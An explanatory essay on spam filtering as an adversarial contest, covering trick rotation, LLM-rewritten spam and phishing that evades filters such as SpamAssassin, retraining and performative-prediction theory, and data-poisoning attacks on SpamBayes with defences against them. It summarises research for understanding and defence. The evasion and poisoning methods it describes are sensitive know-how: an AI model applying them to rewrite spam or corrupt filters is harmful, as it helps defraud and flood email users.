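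Stronger evidence of stability comes from the spam track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of software evaluations supported by the US government. Its organisers tested old and new learning filters on old and new mail, and found that the filters did about equally well on both sets of mail. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail that was even a few weeks old.

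The two results are consistent if spam stays about equally hard to recognise while its details keep changing. A filter trained on recent mail then does about as well in one year as in another, but what it learned soon goes out of date. Montanaro was right to worry about old training mail, even if spam as a whole changes slowly, as Juntunen said.

An important limitation of the TREC result is that the spammers who sent the mail had no chance to respond to the filters being tested. They were trying to beat Hotmail and other services in use at the time. When spammers responded to Hotmail's techniques, they defeated some of them within a week.

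A little evidence comes from SpamAssassin, a filter that spammers did know about. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, followed spam and the filter for two years and found that the filter's effectiveness hardly changed as both evolved. The project was not peer reviewed.

### New tricks, or old ones in rotation?

The TREC tests did not find that newer spam was harder to filter when filters had up-to-date training. It should have been harder if spammers were making steady progress. Spammers may instead rotate their tricks, dropping one when filters catch it and using it again once filters stop catching it.

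In 5.5 million messages from 1998 to 2013, Wang and colleagues found that techniques rose and fell in use, as if spammers were rotating them. The share of spam with embedded HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, and dipped in 2006 and 2008. Links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012. By 2013 about 80% of the messages were simple text, which had also been more common before 2003. In 2008 Kaspersky listed HTML quirks among the ways spammers got past filters, years after Hotmail had fought similar tricks.

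Peaks and troughs alone don't prove that spammers were reusing the same tricks. Spammers can use HTML for formatting as well as disguise, so it can become popular again for reasons unrelated to filters. Links returned after 2011 in a somewhat different form. Wang and colleagues thought that shortened and hidden web addresses might explain the rise. They also found that spammers included many links to legitimate sites such as Facebook, which gave the filter more addresses to check.

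Spammers also used new tricks. About 12% of the archive that Guerra and colleagues studied was a group of messages that mostly got past every SpamAssassin release before 2009. These messages became more common from 2007, and the 2009 release caught practically all of them.

Spammers seem to have rotated among tricks more than they steadily improved. They did add new tricks, but filter makers caught up with most of these, and retraining kept filters about as accurate on new mail as on old. The TREC tests could not have detected progress against the services spammers were actually attacking, so spammers may still have made some there.

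Rotation among techniques is still a problem for a filter that loses its ability to detect old ones. Another 11% of the archive was mostly spam from before 2002, and even the best of the six releases caught only a third of it. Guerra and colleagues thought that an earlier release had probably detected this spam well, and that developers stopped maintaining the rules for it once it became rare. By 2010 it was becoming slightly more common again.

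### Spam written by language models

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can reword an advertisement as often as a spammer likes. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) worked with the email security company Barracuda to measure how many of spammers' messages were written by LLMs. They studied hundreds of thousands of messages from February 2022 to April 2025.

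No one can tell for certain from an email who or what wrote it, so the researchers assumed that people had written nearly all the mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They estimated the false-positive rate from how often a detector flagged those messages as AI-written. All three detection methods they tried showed a steady increase in AI-written mail after the release.

Using the most precise method, Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that LLMs had written at least 51% of the spam by April 2025. The share was 14% for business email compromise, a kind of fraud in which the sender typically asks a senior employee for a money transfer. The estimate depends on old mail being a fair guide to how people write today. If human spammers have changed their style since 2022, the detector may now mistake more of their messages for AI writing.

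This was slower than the response to Hotmail's filters. LLMs did not write half of the spam in the sample until almost two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That figure dates from April 2025, and Barracuda (2026) noted that *MIT Technology Review* was still citing it in February 2026. The current share could be quite different.

The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but they conveyed about as much urgency as the human-written ones. Some were reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda thinks attackers test different wordings to see which ones pass filters and attract more clicks. Hao said the attackers mainly wanted better writing and had not changed their strategies, according to Columbia Engineering.

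None of this shows that AI-written spam gets past filters more often. Barracuda says the better writing is likely to help it do so, but the study used only messages that the company's own systems had detected, so any that fooled those systems are missing from the sample.

Josten and Weis (2024) tested evasion directly in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*. They took old spam that SpamAssassin caught with its default settings and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to make it less aggressive and replace spam-like words while keeping the links. They left the headers, which record details such as how a message travelled, unchanged. Of 1,135 rewritten messages, 107 (9.4%) got past the filter. When they instead replaced suspicious words from a fixed list, only 0.4% got through.

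Their best-known figure, 73.7%, is much higher, but it comes from messages without most of their headers. Removing the headers alone made SpamAssassin miss 91% of the spam. Josten and Weis then used the LLM to rewrite messages that the filter still caught, and 101 of 137 got through. The result suggests that a filter is much more vulnerable to an LLM when it relies mainly on wording than when it can also use the headers. They cautioned that the spam was almost 20 years old and that a better-configured filter might do better.

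Work on phishing, in which a message tries to steal passwords or other private information, suggests the same. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) used GPT-4 and Llama 3 to reword phishing emails, and reports that current detectors had difficulty with the new versions. The detectors it tested included Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint.

Filters can use LLMs too. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro without training them specifically for the task. Both were good at recognising phishing but struggled to tell spam from legitimate mail, a distinction that depends partly on what the recipient wants.

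Rewriting cost Josten and Weis about 0.17 cents per message. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an estimate that a message might earn less than a third of that, so a separate rewrite for every recipient would have lost money at those prices. But a spammer can send each version to thousands of people, which brings the cost per recipient close to zero.

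## What does retraining achieve, and how can it fail?

Each time a mail provider retrains its filter by labeling recent mail and refitting the filter to it, spammers respond to the new version, and the provider has to retrain again.

Retraining often works because a disguise that many spammers use becomes evidence of spam. If they paste the same harmless words into millions of advertisements, the next filter learns from the word counts that those words are common in spam. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), a review of the early attacks on spam filters, reports that retraining defeated every kind of good-word attack that Lowd and Meek had tried, even when some of the new training data were meant to mislead the filter.

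How much retraining helps depends partly on how often the provider deploys a new filter. Suppose spammers need one day to find a way past each one. If the provider retrains and deploys once a week, their spam gets through on six days out of seven. If it does so every two days, their spam gets through half the time. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily shorten the delay, because the provider still has to deploy the new model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

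Retraining also needs correct labels. The easiest labels to get are the filter's own classifications, and some filters retrain on every message using them. But if a disguised advertisement gets through, such a filter learns it as an example of legitimate mail, and the disguise works better next time. Labels from people avoid this problem, but they take time to collect, and few people look through their spam folder for legitimate messages to report.

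The third influence is how easily the adversary can adapt again. Retraining makes one list of good words useless, but a spammer who can download another list loses very little. If the provider has to pay for thousands of new labels each time, it may be spending more than the spammer.

### A word that keeps changing sides

Dalvi and colleagues designed a filter to counter one exact attack, and it did well after the spammer had adapted once. They also let both sides keep adapting to see how the contest would end.

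Dalvi and colleagues kept the same messages and the limit of 20 added words. Both sides began each round with the same naive Bayes model of the previous round's filter. The spammer took the strongest good words from that model and added them to the original spam. The defender classified the altered mail with a filter built to expect these additions, then fitted a new naive Bayes model to the altered mail and the filter's verdicts, which both sides used in the next round.

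The contest never settled. The filter's measured average utility, which is its points for correct decisions minus its penalties for mistakes, alternated between two values.

An example with invented numbers shows why. It tracks the word "grammar" through four rounds. The word appears in 10% of legitimate mail in every round. It appears in 1% of spam when spammers don't alter their messages, and in 60% when they add it as a disguise. Each filter learns only from the previous round's mail.

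| Round | Share of training spam with "grammar" | Log-odds of "grammar" | What spammers do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | ln(0.01/0.10) = −2.3 | Add it to their messages |
| 2 | 60% | ln(0.60/0.10) = +1.8 | Stop adding it |
| 3 | 1% | ln(0.01/0.10) = −2.3 | Add it again |
| 4 | 60% | ln(0.60/0.10) = +1.8 | Stop adding it |

In round 2 the filter can catch a trick that spammers have just dropped. By round 3 it has unlearned the trick, so they can use it again. Spammers can keep this going by alternating between just two sets of words.

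Even so, the filter designed to anticipate the attack did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, and its advantage was largest when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 1,000.

The cycle depends on the experiment's setup, in which the spammer looked only one step ahead, the underlying advertisements never changed, and each round's model was trained on only the latest mail. A provider that also trained on older mail would see a different pattern. Suppose that in the invented example each filter trains on the original mail plus the mail from all earlier rounds, in equal amounts. The log-odds of "grammar" are then −2.3 in round 1, +1.1 in round 2, +0.7 in round 3 and +0.5 in round 4, so spammers leave the word alone after using it once. It doesn't look like a good word again until round 7, when adding it would lower a message's score by only 0.06.

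*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data kept from earlier rounds converges in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. Retraining with the earlier data also converged faster in their tests.

But keeping old mail makes a filter slower to learn new tricks. In round 2, the filter with a long memory gives "grammar" +1.1 instead of +1.8, because the old mail dilutes the evidence of the new trick. In the TREC tests, filters did much better with recent training mail, so a provider has to balance learning new tricks quickly against remembering the old ones.

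### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues' proof that retraining can settle, which the first section described in words, rests on a condition with three symbols:

ε < γ / β

ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the model's settings move by some distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance. (The distance between two data sets is, roughly, how far you would have to shift the average example to turn one set into the other.) β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. γ is the loss's strong convexity, which is the least curvature that the bowl has anywhere. A bowl with a large γ has steep sides and a well-defined lowest point.

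The condition comes from following a small change around the loop:

1. Two versions of the model differ by a distance x.
2. The data they produce differ by at most εx.
3. This changes the slope of the loss by at most βεx.
4. The lowest point of the bowl, which is where the refitted model ends up, therefore moves by at most βεx/γ.

So each refit multiplies the distance between the two versions by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the distance keeps shrinking, and retraining approaches a single stable model wherever it started. At 0.5, ten refits cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit, so in practice people stop when the updates are small enough. If εβ/γ is 1 or more, the distance may not shrink, and Perdomo and colleagues constructed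 problems of this kind where retraining never converges.

One experiment tested retraining on simulated loan applicants, using real credit data on 18,357 people. A bank fits a model that predicts who will default, and the applicants change three of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. An applicant who moves the features by a distance d incurs a penalty of d²/(2ε), so a larger ε makes manipulation easier. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large.

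The condition guarantees success but isn't always necessary for it. Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining in which the bank adjusts the model slightly each round instead of refitting it completely. This converged for small values of ε, although none of the values they tried met the stricter condition their proof requires for that method.

Spammers break the condition in a more basic way, because their response can be abrupt. Suppose "workshop" has log-odds of −2.31 and "grammar" −2.30, and spammers add only "workshop", the stronger word. If a refit moves one of the weights by 0.02, the order can flip, and spammers then switch to "grammar" in every message they send. The closer the two weights are, the smaller the change that can cause this same shift in the data, so no finite ε is large enough to satisfy the condition.

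Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of what a jump can do. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is one half or more, the outcome is 0, and otherwise it is 1. When the model predicts 1, every outcome is 0, so the refitted model predicts 0. Every outcome is then 1, so the next refit predicts 1 again. Retraining alternates between the two predictions forever, and the squared error after each refit is 1, the largest possible. Always predicting one half, without retraining, would give a squared error of 0.25.

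Farina and Perdomo call the restriction to weak and smooth responses "patently false in practice". They note that a response jumps whenever someone acts on a prediction only above a threshold, as doctors do when they treat only patients whose predicted risk is high enough. A spam filter also uses a threshold to decide which messages to block. Without the restriction, there may be no stable model, and even when one exists, finding it can be computationally intractable.

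### A stable model can still be a bad one

A stable model doesn't necessarily make the fewest errors once the data have changed in response to it, because another model might lead to data that are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With numbers chosen for this illustration, suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 0.75, which is also the true probability. The model with the lowest average squared error has θ = 0.33. It predicts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77, but its error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the retrained model. The higher prediction makes heads more likely and the coin therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the inaccurate forecast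 adds.

The gap is tiny here, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that the settings of a stable model and of the best one differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. But that limit can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a problem with just one stable model, which has the highest error of all possible models when each is tested on the data it causes. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining is guaranteed to converge. The updates would get smaller, so retraining would appear to be working even as it approached the worst available model.

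When spammers and the provider both stop adapting, that is therefore weak evidence that the spam filter works. The filter may be blocking nearly all spam, or spammers may have found a disguise that retraining can't remove.

### Using several filters at random

If no single model is stable, the defender can choose among several at random. Farina and Perdomo call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss than the mixture on the data that the mixture's members produce. In the example where the outcome flips at one half, the defender can predict 0.50 half the time and 0.49 the other half. The outcomes are then zeros and ones in equal numbers, and the average squared error is about 0.255. The best single prediction for those outcomes would have scored 0.25, so refitting would barely reduce the error.

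They proved that such a mixture always exists if the loss is convex, however abruptly the data change in response to the model. Their method finds one with a number of deployments that grows roughly in proportion to the number of settings in the model. This is far fewer than earlier methods need when the mixture has to be very close to stable. The method is still impractical for a filter like Microsoft's, which had nearly 290,000 features and would need hundreds of thousands of deployments under this guarantee.

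Randomising also has support from game theory. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, note that Dalvi and colleagues' main analysis lets each side adapt only once. They looked instead for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own, and found that in equilibrium the defender has to randomise.

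In this model, each kind of attack brings the attacker some reward, and the defender's best filters block everything whose reward is above a limit. If the limit is fixed, attackers choose the most rewarding attack just below it. The defender then does better by lowering the limit, and the attackers switch to attacks just below the new one. Eventually the limit is so low that the filter blocks too many legitimate users, and the defender raises it. If the defender instead chooses the limit at random, with the right probabilities, attackers no longer have a single best choice just below it. They end up imitating normal behaviour, but only the kinds that bring them the most reward.

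This requires the defender to know how much each attack is worth to the attacker and how often legitimate users do the same thing. The model also assumes that attackers who are caught keep their reward but incur a fixed penalty. This assumption fits an app store, where a malicious app can earn money for weeks before the store removes it. It fits email less well, because an advertisement can't produce sales if the filter keeps it out of the inbox.

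### Choosing a filter with the response in mind

A provider can try to predict, before any attack, how spammers will respond to a filter, and choose the filter that will do best after they respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it before responding. The provider leads because its filter is already running when spammers write their messages.

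Suppose filter A catches 99% of today's spam but only 20% once spammers adapt to it, while filter B catches 90% today and 80% after they adapt. A provider that tests only on past mail will choose A, but one that acts as a Stackelberg leader will account for the adaptation and choose B. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the leader wants the model with the lowest loss on the data that model causes, whether or not the model is a fixed point of retraining.

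To predict how spammers would respond, the provider has to make assumptions about what they want and what they can do. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential 2011 model by Brückner and Scheffer. The model assumes that spammers want to fool the filter while changing their messages as little as possible. Its mathematics guarantees that they have exactly one best response, which makes the problem much easier to solve. But real spammers may have several equally good ways to disguise a message, and the filter may handle some of them better than others.

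Benfield and colleagues allowed for several best responses and assumed that the spammer picks the one that hurts the filter most. Their spammer chooses how often each word should appear in newly generated spam, rather than editing individual messages, and the filter trains on a mixture of real and generated mail.

Researchers collected 68,338 emails from the TREC collections, trained filters on the earliest 2,000, and tested them on each later year without retraining. An ordinary logistic regression filter got steadily worse as the mail got newer. The Stackelberg filter, which prepares for future spam, generally did worse than the ordinary one up to 2001, while spam still looked like the training mail, but did better in later years, once spam had changed.

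The benefit depended heavily on the amount of generated spam and on the simulated spammer's starting point. The benefit was greatest when the generated spam amounted to 5% or 7.5% of the real training spam, and a share of 25% gave the worst results in every year but one. The most reliable starting point was the word frequencies of real messages, which meant the spammer modified existing mail instead of inventing it from scratch.

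In every year from 2003, the method beat Brückner and Scheffer's with at least one of the seven shares, but a provider would have to choose the share before seeing the future mail. The test also has the same limitation as the TREC experiments in the previous section, because the spammers who wrote this mail were not responding to Benfield and colleagues' filter.

### Retraining on simulated attacks

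Another way to get ahead is to run the whole loop inside the laboratory. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, did this with a program that plays the spammer:

1. Train a filter on the original data.
2. For each spam message in those data, let the program find the disguise that works best against the current filter.
3. Add every new disguise to the training data, with the label "spam".
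4. Train again, and repeat until the program produces no new disguises.

In the experiments this took between 5 and 20 rounds. The process must stop if the number of possible messages is finite, because the method never discards a disguise. In the repeated game, by contrast, the filter kept unlearning old tricks.

Li and colleagues also proved that if the filter's total training error is low when the loop stops, the filter also does well when the simulated spammer disguises the training messages. By then, the training data already contains the best disguise for each training message against the final filter, so the total training error includes the error on those disguises. The proof requires all the added disguises to stay in the data at full weight, so a designer who removed some of them to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail would lose the guarantee.

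Tests of the method used the Enron emails, with 2,000 word features and three kinds of learning algorithm. When messages were easy to change, the ordinary filters did badly under attack, while the retrained ones did about equally well whether changes were easy or hard. Without an attack, the retrained filters were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones.

With 30 features, retraining did nearly as well as an algorithm that solves the Stackelberg problem directly. The direct algorithm can handle only 10 to 30 features, so it is of little use for real email, whereas retraining works with thousands.

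The provider again has to assume something about the spammer. Li and colleagues' program alters a message to look as legitimate as possible, subject to a penalty that grows as the message moves further from the original. To test what happens if the provider misjudges this penalty, they trained the filter with one penalty formula and attacked it with another, and the filter remained effective. The proof needs a stronger assumption, that the program finds the best disguise, so it doesn't cover a real spammer who finds a better one.

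The study also used data from an earlier experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. People were much worse at this than the program was. Retraining the filter on disguises from a model of the participants' behaviour made it considerably more robust, both to that model and to the changes the participants had actually made. This suggests that a simulated spammer doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful.

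But all of these simulated attackers changed the words in a message, which were what the filter measured. If spammers move the advertisement into an image, as they did in the 2000s, the simulated disguises no longer resemble the attack. Simulation can spare a provider many rounds of attack and retraining against tricks the provider can imagine, but the provider still needs real mail to discover the others.

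### Poisoning the training mail

Retraining also gives an attacker a chance to poison the filter. A filter that learns from incoming mail will learn from whatever an attacker sends it, including messages sent only to make the next filter worse.

Graham-Cumming attacked a filter that retrained on its own classifications. He sent it messages it was certain to classify as spam, each containing one random eight-letter word such as "HLAHEJGE". The filter scored each word by the share of training spam that contained it, so as these messages accumulated, every real spam word appeared in a smaller share and counted for less.

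The attack worked, but it took 341,700 nonsense messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. A provider could stop it by deleting rare words from the filter's memory, or by not training the filter on its own classifications. He concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

Two years later, in 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, described an attack that took much less effort. It aimed to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail. If the filter blocks enough of it, users have to search their spam folders or turn the filter off, and either way they see the spam.

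An attacker sends emails that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The user or the filter correctly labels these emails as spam. At the next retraining, the filter raises the spam score of every word in them, including words that the user's friends and colleagues write.

SpamBayes scores a word by comparing how common it is in spam and in legitimate mail:

spam score of a word = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with it + share of legitimate mail with it)

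The filter then adjusts this score slightly for rare words. Suppose it has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a colleague's surname appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The surname scores 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. If the filter then learns from 101 attack emails, labeled as spam, that all contain the surname, the name appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.68. The same emails would hardly change the score of a word that appears in 90% of all mail. The attack works because the words that best identify a person's legitimate mail are often rare, so a hundred extra messages can outweigh all the earlier evidence about them.

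Nelson and colleagues tested this attack with a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They built the attack emails from the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts. Adding 101 of these emails, about 1% of the training messages, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter. Emails built from an ordinary English dictionary did less damage because they lacked the slang and misspellings found in real messages.

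The attack is easier to notice than the 1% figure suggests. When the Usenet attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail combined, so at 1% they contained about three times as many. A provider could easily notice an email that is 90,000 words long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that an attack with fewer words would probably be harder to detect, and they didn't try to hide theirs.

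An attacker also has to send more messages to make up one per cent of a larger training set. In a set of 10,000, one per cent is 100 messages, which anyone can send. Microsoft trained its 2007 filter on over a million messages, so an attacker would have needed to get about 10,000 emails into the sample that volunteers labelled.

A more selective version of the attack needs fewer words. A company that wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid could send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target messages, using 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The attack affects few other messages, so the customer has little reason to suspect it.

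### Rejecting examples that do harm

The obvious defence is to test each message before learning from it. Nelson and colleagues called their version Reject On Negative Impact. The defender draws a training set of 20 messages and a test set of 50, trains one filter with the new message and another without it, and compares their mistakes on the test set. The defender repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the message if it causes too many extra mistakes on average.

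In a small trial, each dictionary email, when used for training, made the filter correctly deliver at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced that number by more than 4.4. A limit between those two values rejects all the attack emails and keeps all the ordinary spam.

That margin is encouraging but not wide, and it comes from very small training sets. One message out of 21 has far more influence than one out of 10,000, which is why the test can detect the harm at all and why ordinary spam sometimes looked fairly harmful. An attacker who knew about the test could presumably send more emails with fewer words in each, so that each did less damage than the limit allows. Nelson and colleagues didn't test this.

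They also tried leaving the poisoned messages in and moving the filter's thresholds instead. They reasoned that the attack raises the scores of all mail, so legitimate messages should still score lower than spam. With the new thresholds, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all the spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training messages, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

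Rejecting harmful examples failed completely against the selective attack. The test measures damage only to mail the defender already has, and the competitor's bid hasn't arrived yet. An email full of the competitor's product names therefore looks like any other spam, and the filter learns from it.

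## Why has email stayed usable?

Spammers can beat a filter based only on a message's words, and retraining stops each trick only until they find the next one. Email has stayed usable for most people because mail providers also judge the sender, and they learn from far more mail than any spammer sees. Bulk spam also earns so little that a good filter can make it unprofitable. Targeted fraud is harder to stop this way because one success can pay for hundreds of failures.

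### How much spam gets through?

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) repeats the 99.9% figure, but only for phishing and malware, and all of these figures are Google's own measurements.

Ten million blocked messages a minute is 14.4 billion a day. If that is 99.9% of the spam, about 14 million messages a day still get through. *Gmail Statistics (2026)* (Expanded Ramblings, 2026) gives 1.8 billion as a common estimate of Gmail's users, so the average user would see one missed message every four months. At a blocking rate of 99%, the average user would see one every 12 days.

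Anyone who finds more junk than that in their inbox is either unlucky or counts as spam some messages that Google doesn't. A provider can count a missed message only if someone later recognises it as spam, for example when the recipient reports it. A fraud that fools both the filter and the reader goes into the statistics as ordinary mail.

In late 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credited a new language model with blocking 20% more spam than before. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can't stop 20% more of the same spam, because only 0.1% is left. Both figures can be right only if the amount of spam grew, Google began to count more messages as spam, or the 20% refers to one part of the system.

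Independent tests avoid some of these problems because the testers decide what is spam. In *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) tested filters for Virus Bulletin, a company that certifies security products. Over 16 days in May 2026, they sent each product the same 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones as the mail arrived. Nine of the eleven products with published results caught between 99.4% and 99.99% of the spam and blocked none of the legitimate messages. Rspamd, a free open-source filter, caught 68% of the spam and blocked 39 legitimate messages. Its paid version caught 93% and blocked two.

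These results probably make filters look somewhat better than they are. Half of the products took part privately, so their results are unpublished, and the published results don't include Gmail or Outlook. Most of the spam came from Project Honey Pot, which collects mail sent to trap addresses and so misses mail that a criminal writes to one particular person, such as an accountant. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) had warned that a 98% catch rate in its test doesn't mean a product will catch 98% of a customer's spam.

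The perfect record on legitimate mail is also weaker evidence than it looks. A filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate message in 400 would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 1,177 of them. Such a filter would block one legitimate message every ten days, on average, for someone who receives 40 a day.

The best results in spam filter tests have changed little in a decade. Bitdefender's filter caught 99.99% of the spam with no false positives in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016), and 99.98%, again with none, in May 2026. Catch rates have fallen at times. Virus Bulletin (2012) reported a recovery after a drop earlier that year. The spam differs from test to test, so small differences in catch rate between years mean little.

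Some filtering also happens after delivery. Microsoft (2026) describes removing dangerous messages from mailboxes as an increasingly important backstop. When it compared its own product with rival email gateways, Microsoft counted a threat as missed if the product hadn't detected it before delivery, and found that its own product missed the fewest serious threats. A different rule for when to count a miss could change such a ranking.

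### Judging the sender

All these figures describe whole systems, so they don't show how much the learned classifier contributes. One hint is that SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam in Josten and Weis's test after they removed most of the headers.

Much of what a filter can learn from headers concerns the sender. The simplest defence is a blacklist of internet addresses that have recently sent spam. A mail server can refuse a message from a listed address without reading it. In the 2000s most blacklists were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was listed, then moved to another. Blacklists can also harm innocent senders, such as a company that takes over a spammer's old address.

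Blacklists pushed spammers towards botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Each computer has its own address and, at first, a clean record. The people who infected the computers often rented them out, in one case for $3 per computer per month.

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) tracked 40,864 computers in the Storm botnet and checked them against a widely used blacklist, which listed 81% of them at some point. Most of these had been listed, typically for more than four days, before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. Half of the other listed computers were added within an hour and a half of receiving their orders. Most mail services accepted less spam from a computer after it was listed, though some ignored the listing.

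Providers used this information differently. Hotmail refused most of Storm's spam on arrival, while Gmail accepted much of it and then moved it to the junk folder.

A blacklist says nothing about whether a message really comes from the company it names, because anyone can type any sender's address into an email. Three standards now deal with this:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
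- DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. The receiving server checks it with a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC requires at least one of these checks to succeed for the domain that the reader sees in the "From" line. It also lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

When Microsoft and others introduced Sender ID, a sender authentication system related to SPF, in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and published accurate records for them, so their messages passed the check.

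Authentication was still useful because it establishes who sent a message. If a bank's mail always carries a valid signature, a filter can trust mail from the bank without trusting everyone who uses its name. The filter can then keep a record of how each domain behaves. A spammer can abandon a domain with a bad record and register another for less than a dollar, but the new domain has no record of sending mail that people wanted, so the provider can treat it with suspicion until it has one.

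Gmail's rules for bulk senders took effect on 1 February 2024 and apply to anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail, according to Expanded Ramblings. Leave Me Alone, an email software company, says the rules require authentication and a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing mail, and that senders must act on unsubscribe requests within 48 hours. Google also recommends that bulk senders keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and avoid reaching 0.3%. For a sender whose 5,000 daily messages all reach an inbox, that means keeping complaints below 5 a day and avoiding 15. Rewording an unsolicited advertisement may get it past a filter, but it won't stop recipients from reporting it as spam.

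Providers also have to stop spammers from opening accounts with them, since mail from Hotmail or Gmail has a good reputation. They can limit how much a new account may send and ask new users to solve a puzzle that is easier for people than for software. Hotmail's engineers had surprising success with measures that made sending spam from its accounts more expensive.

The limits matter because accounts are cheap. Researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts for roughly $5,000, or four cents each. If an email account cost the same and could send only 100 messages before the provider closed it, a spammer would pay $400 for enough accounts to send a million messages, about five times what spammers for hire charged in 2008 for the entire job.

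A criminal can avoid building a reputation as a sender by sending mail through a service that already has a good one. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing email that someone sent through Jira, a service companies use to track support requests. The email warned the recipient that their Danish web domain had been suspended and linked to a fake site for reactivating it. It had a valid DKIM signature because it came from the company that runs Jira.

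Another message probably came from a hijacked Microsoft 365 account. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's filter rated it unlikely to be spam. Its body contained only a short request to process a purchase order. The dangerous link was inside an attached Word document, so a filter that scanned only the body would have missed it.

### A hundred thousand labels a day

A large provider can learn about a new trick from all its users at once. For example, 100,000 Hotmail volunteers a day labelled messages that the program had picked for them. This gave Microsoft labels for both spam and good mail, whereas people who report messages on their own mostly report spam that reached their inbox.

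Suppose a new disguise appears in one message out of every thousand. A filter trained on 100,000 labelled messages a day would get about 100 examples on the first day, while a personal filter trained on 50 messages a day would get about one every 20 days. Spammers can't avoid supplying these examples, because a bulk campaign has to reach many people to make money.

Spammers can use test accounts to learn whether a message was delivered, but not why it was blocked. The provider can see how many accounts the campaign reached, which computers sent it and how users labeled it. Spammers can corrupt some of these labels, as described in the previous section, but they need more false labels as the provider collects more real ones.

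Labels have also become cheaper to use. Google's new language model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Gmail's systems did before.

Google scans more than 300 billion attachments a week, and 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. Even a complete list of yesterday's malicious files would miss many of today's, so the filter has to recognise what new files have in common with old ones.

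### What a spammer earns

Kanich and colleagues measured the income from spam by infiltrating the Storm botnet. Storm's controllers sent orders through intermediate computers, and the researchers ran eight of these. The researchers changed the links in some of the spam so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the advertised sites. Nobody received extra spam because of the study.

One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, the infected computers received orders to send about 348 million of its messages. After excluding automated visits, the researchers counted visitors to the copied site from roughly 10,500 internet addresses. Only 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12 million messages.

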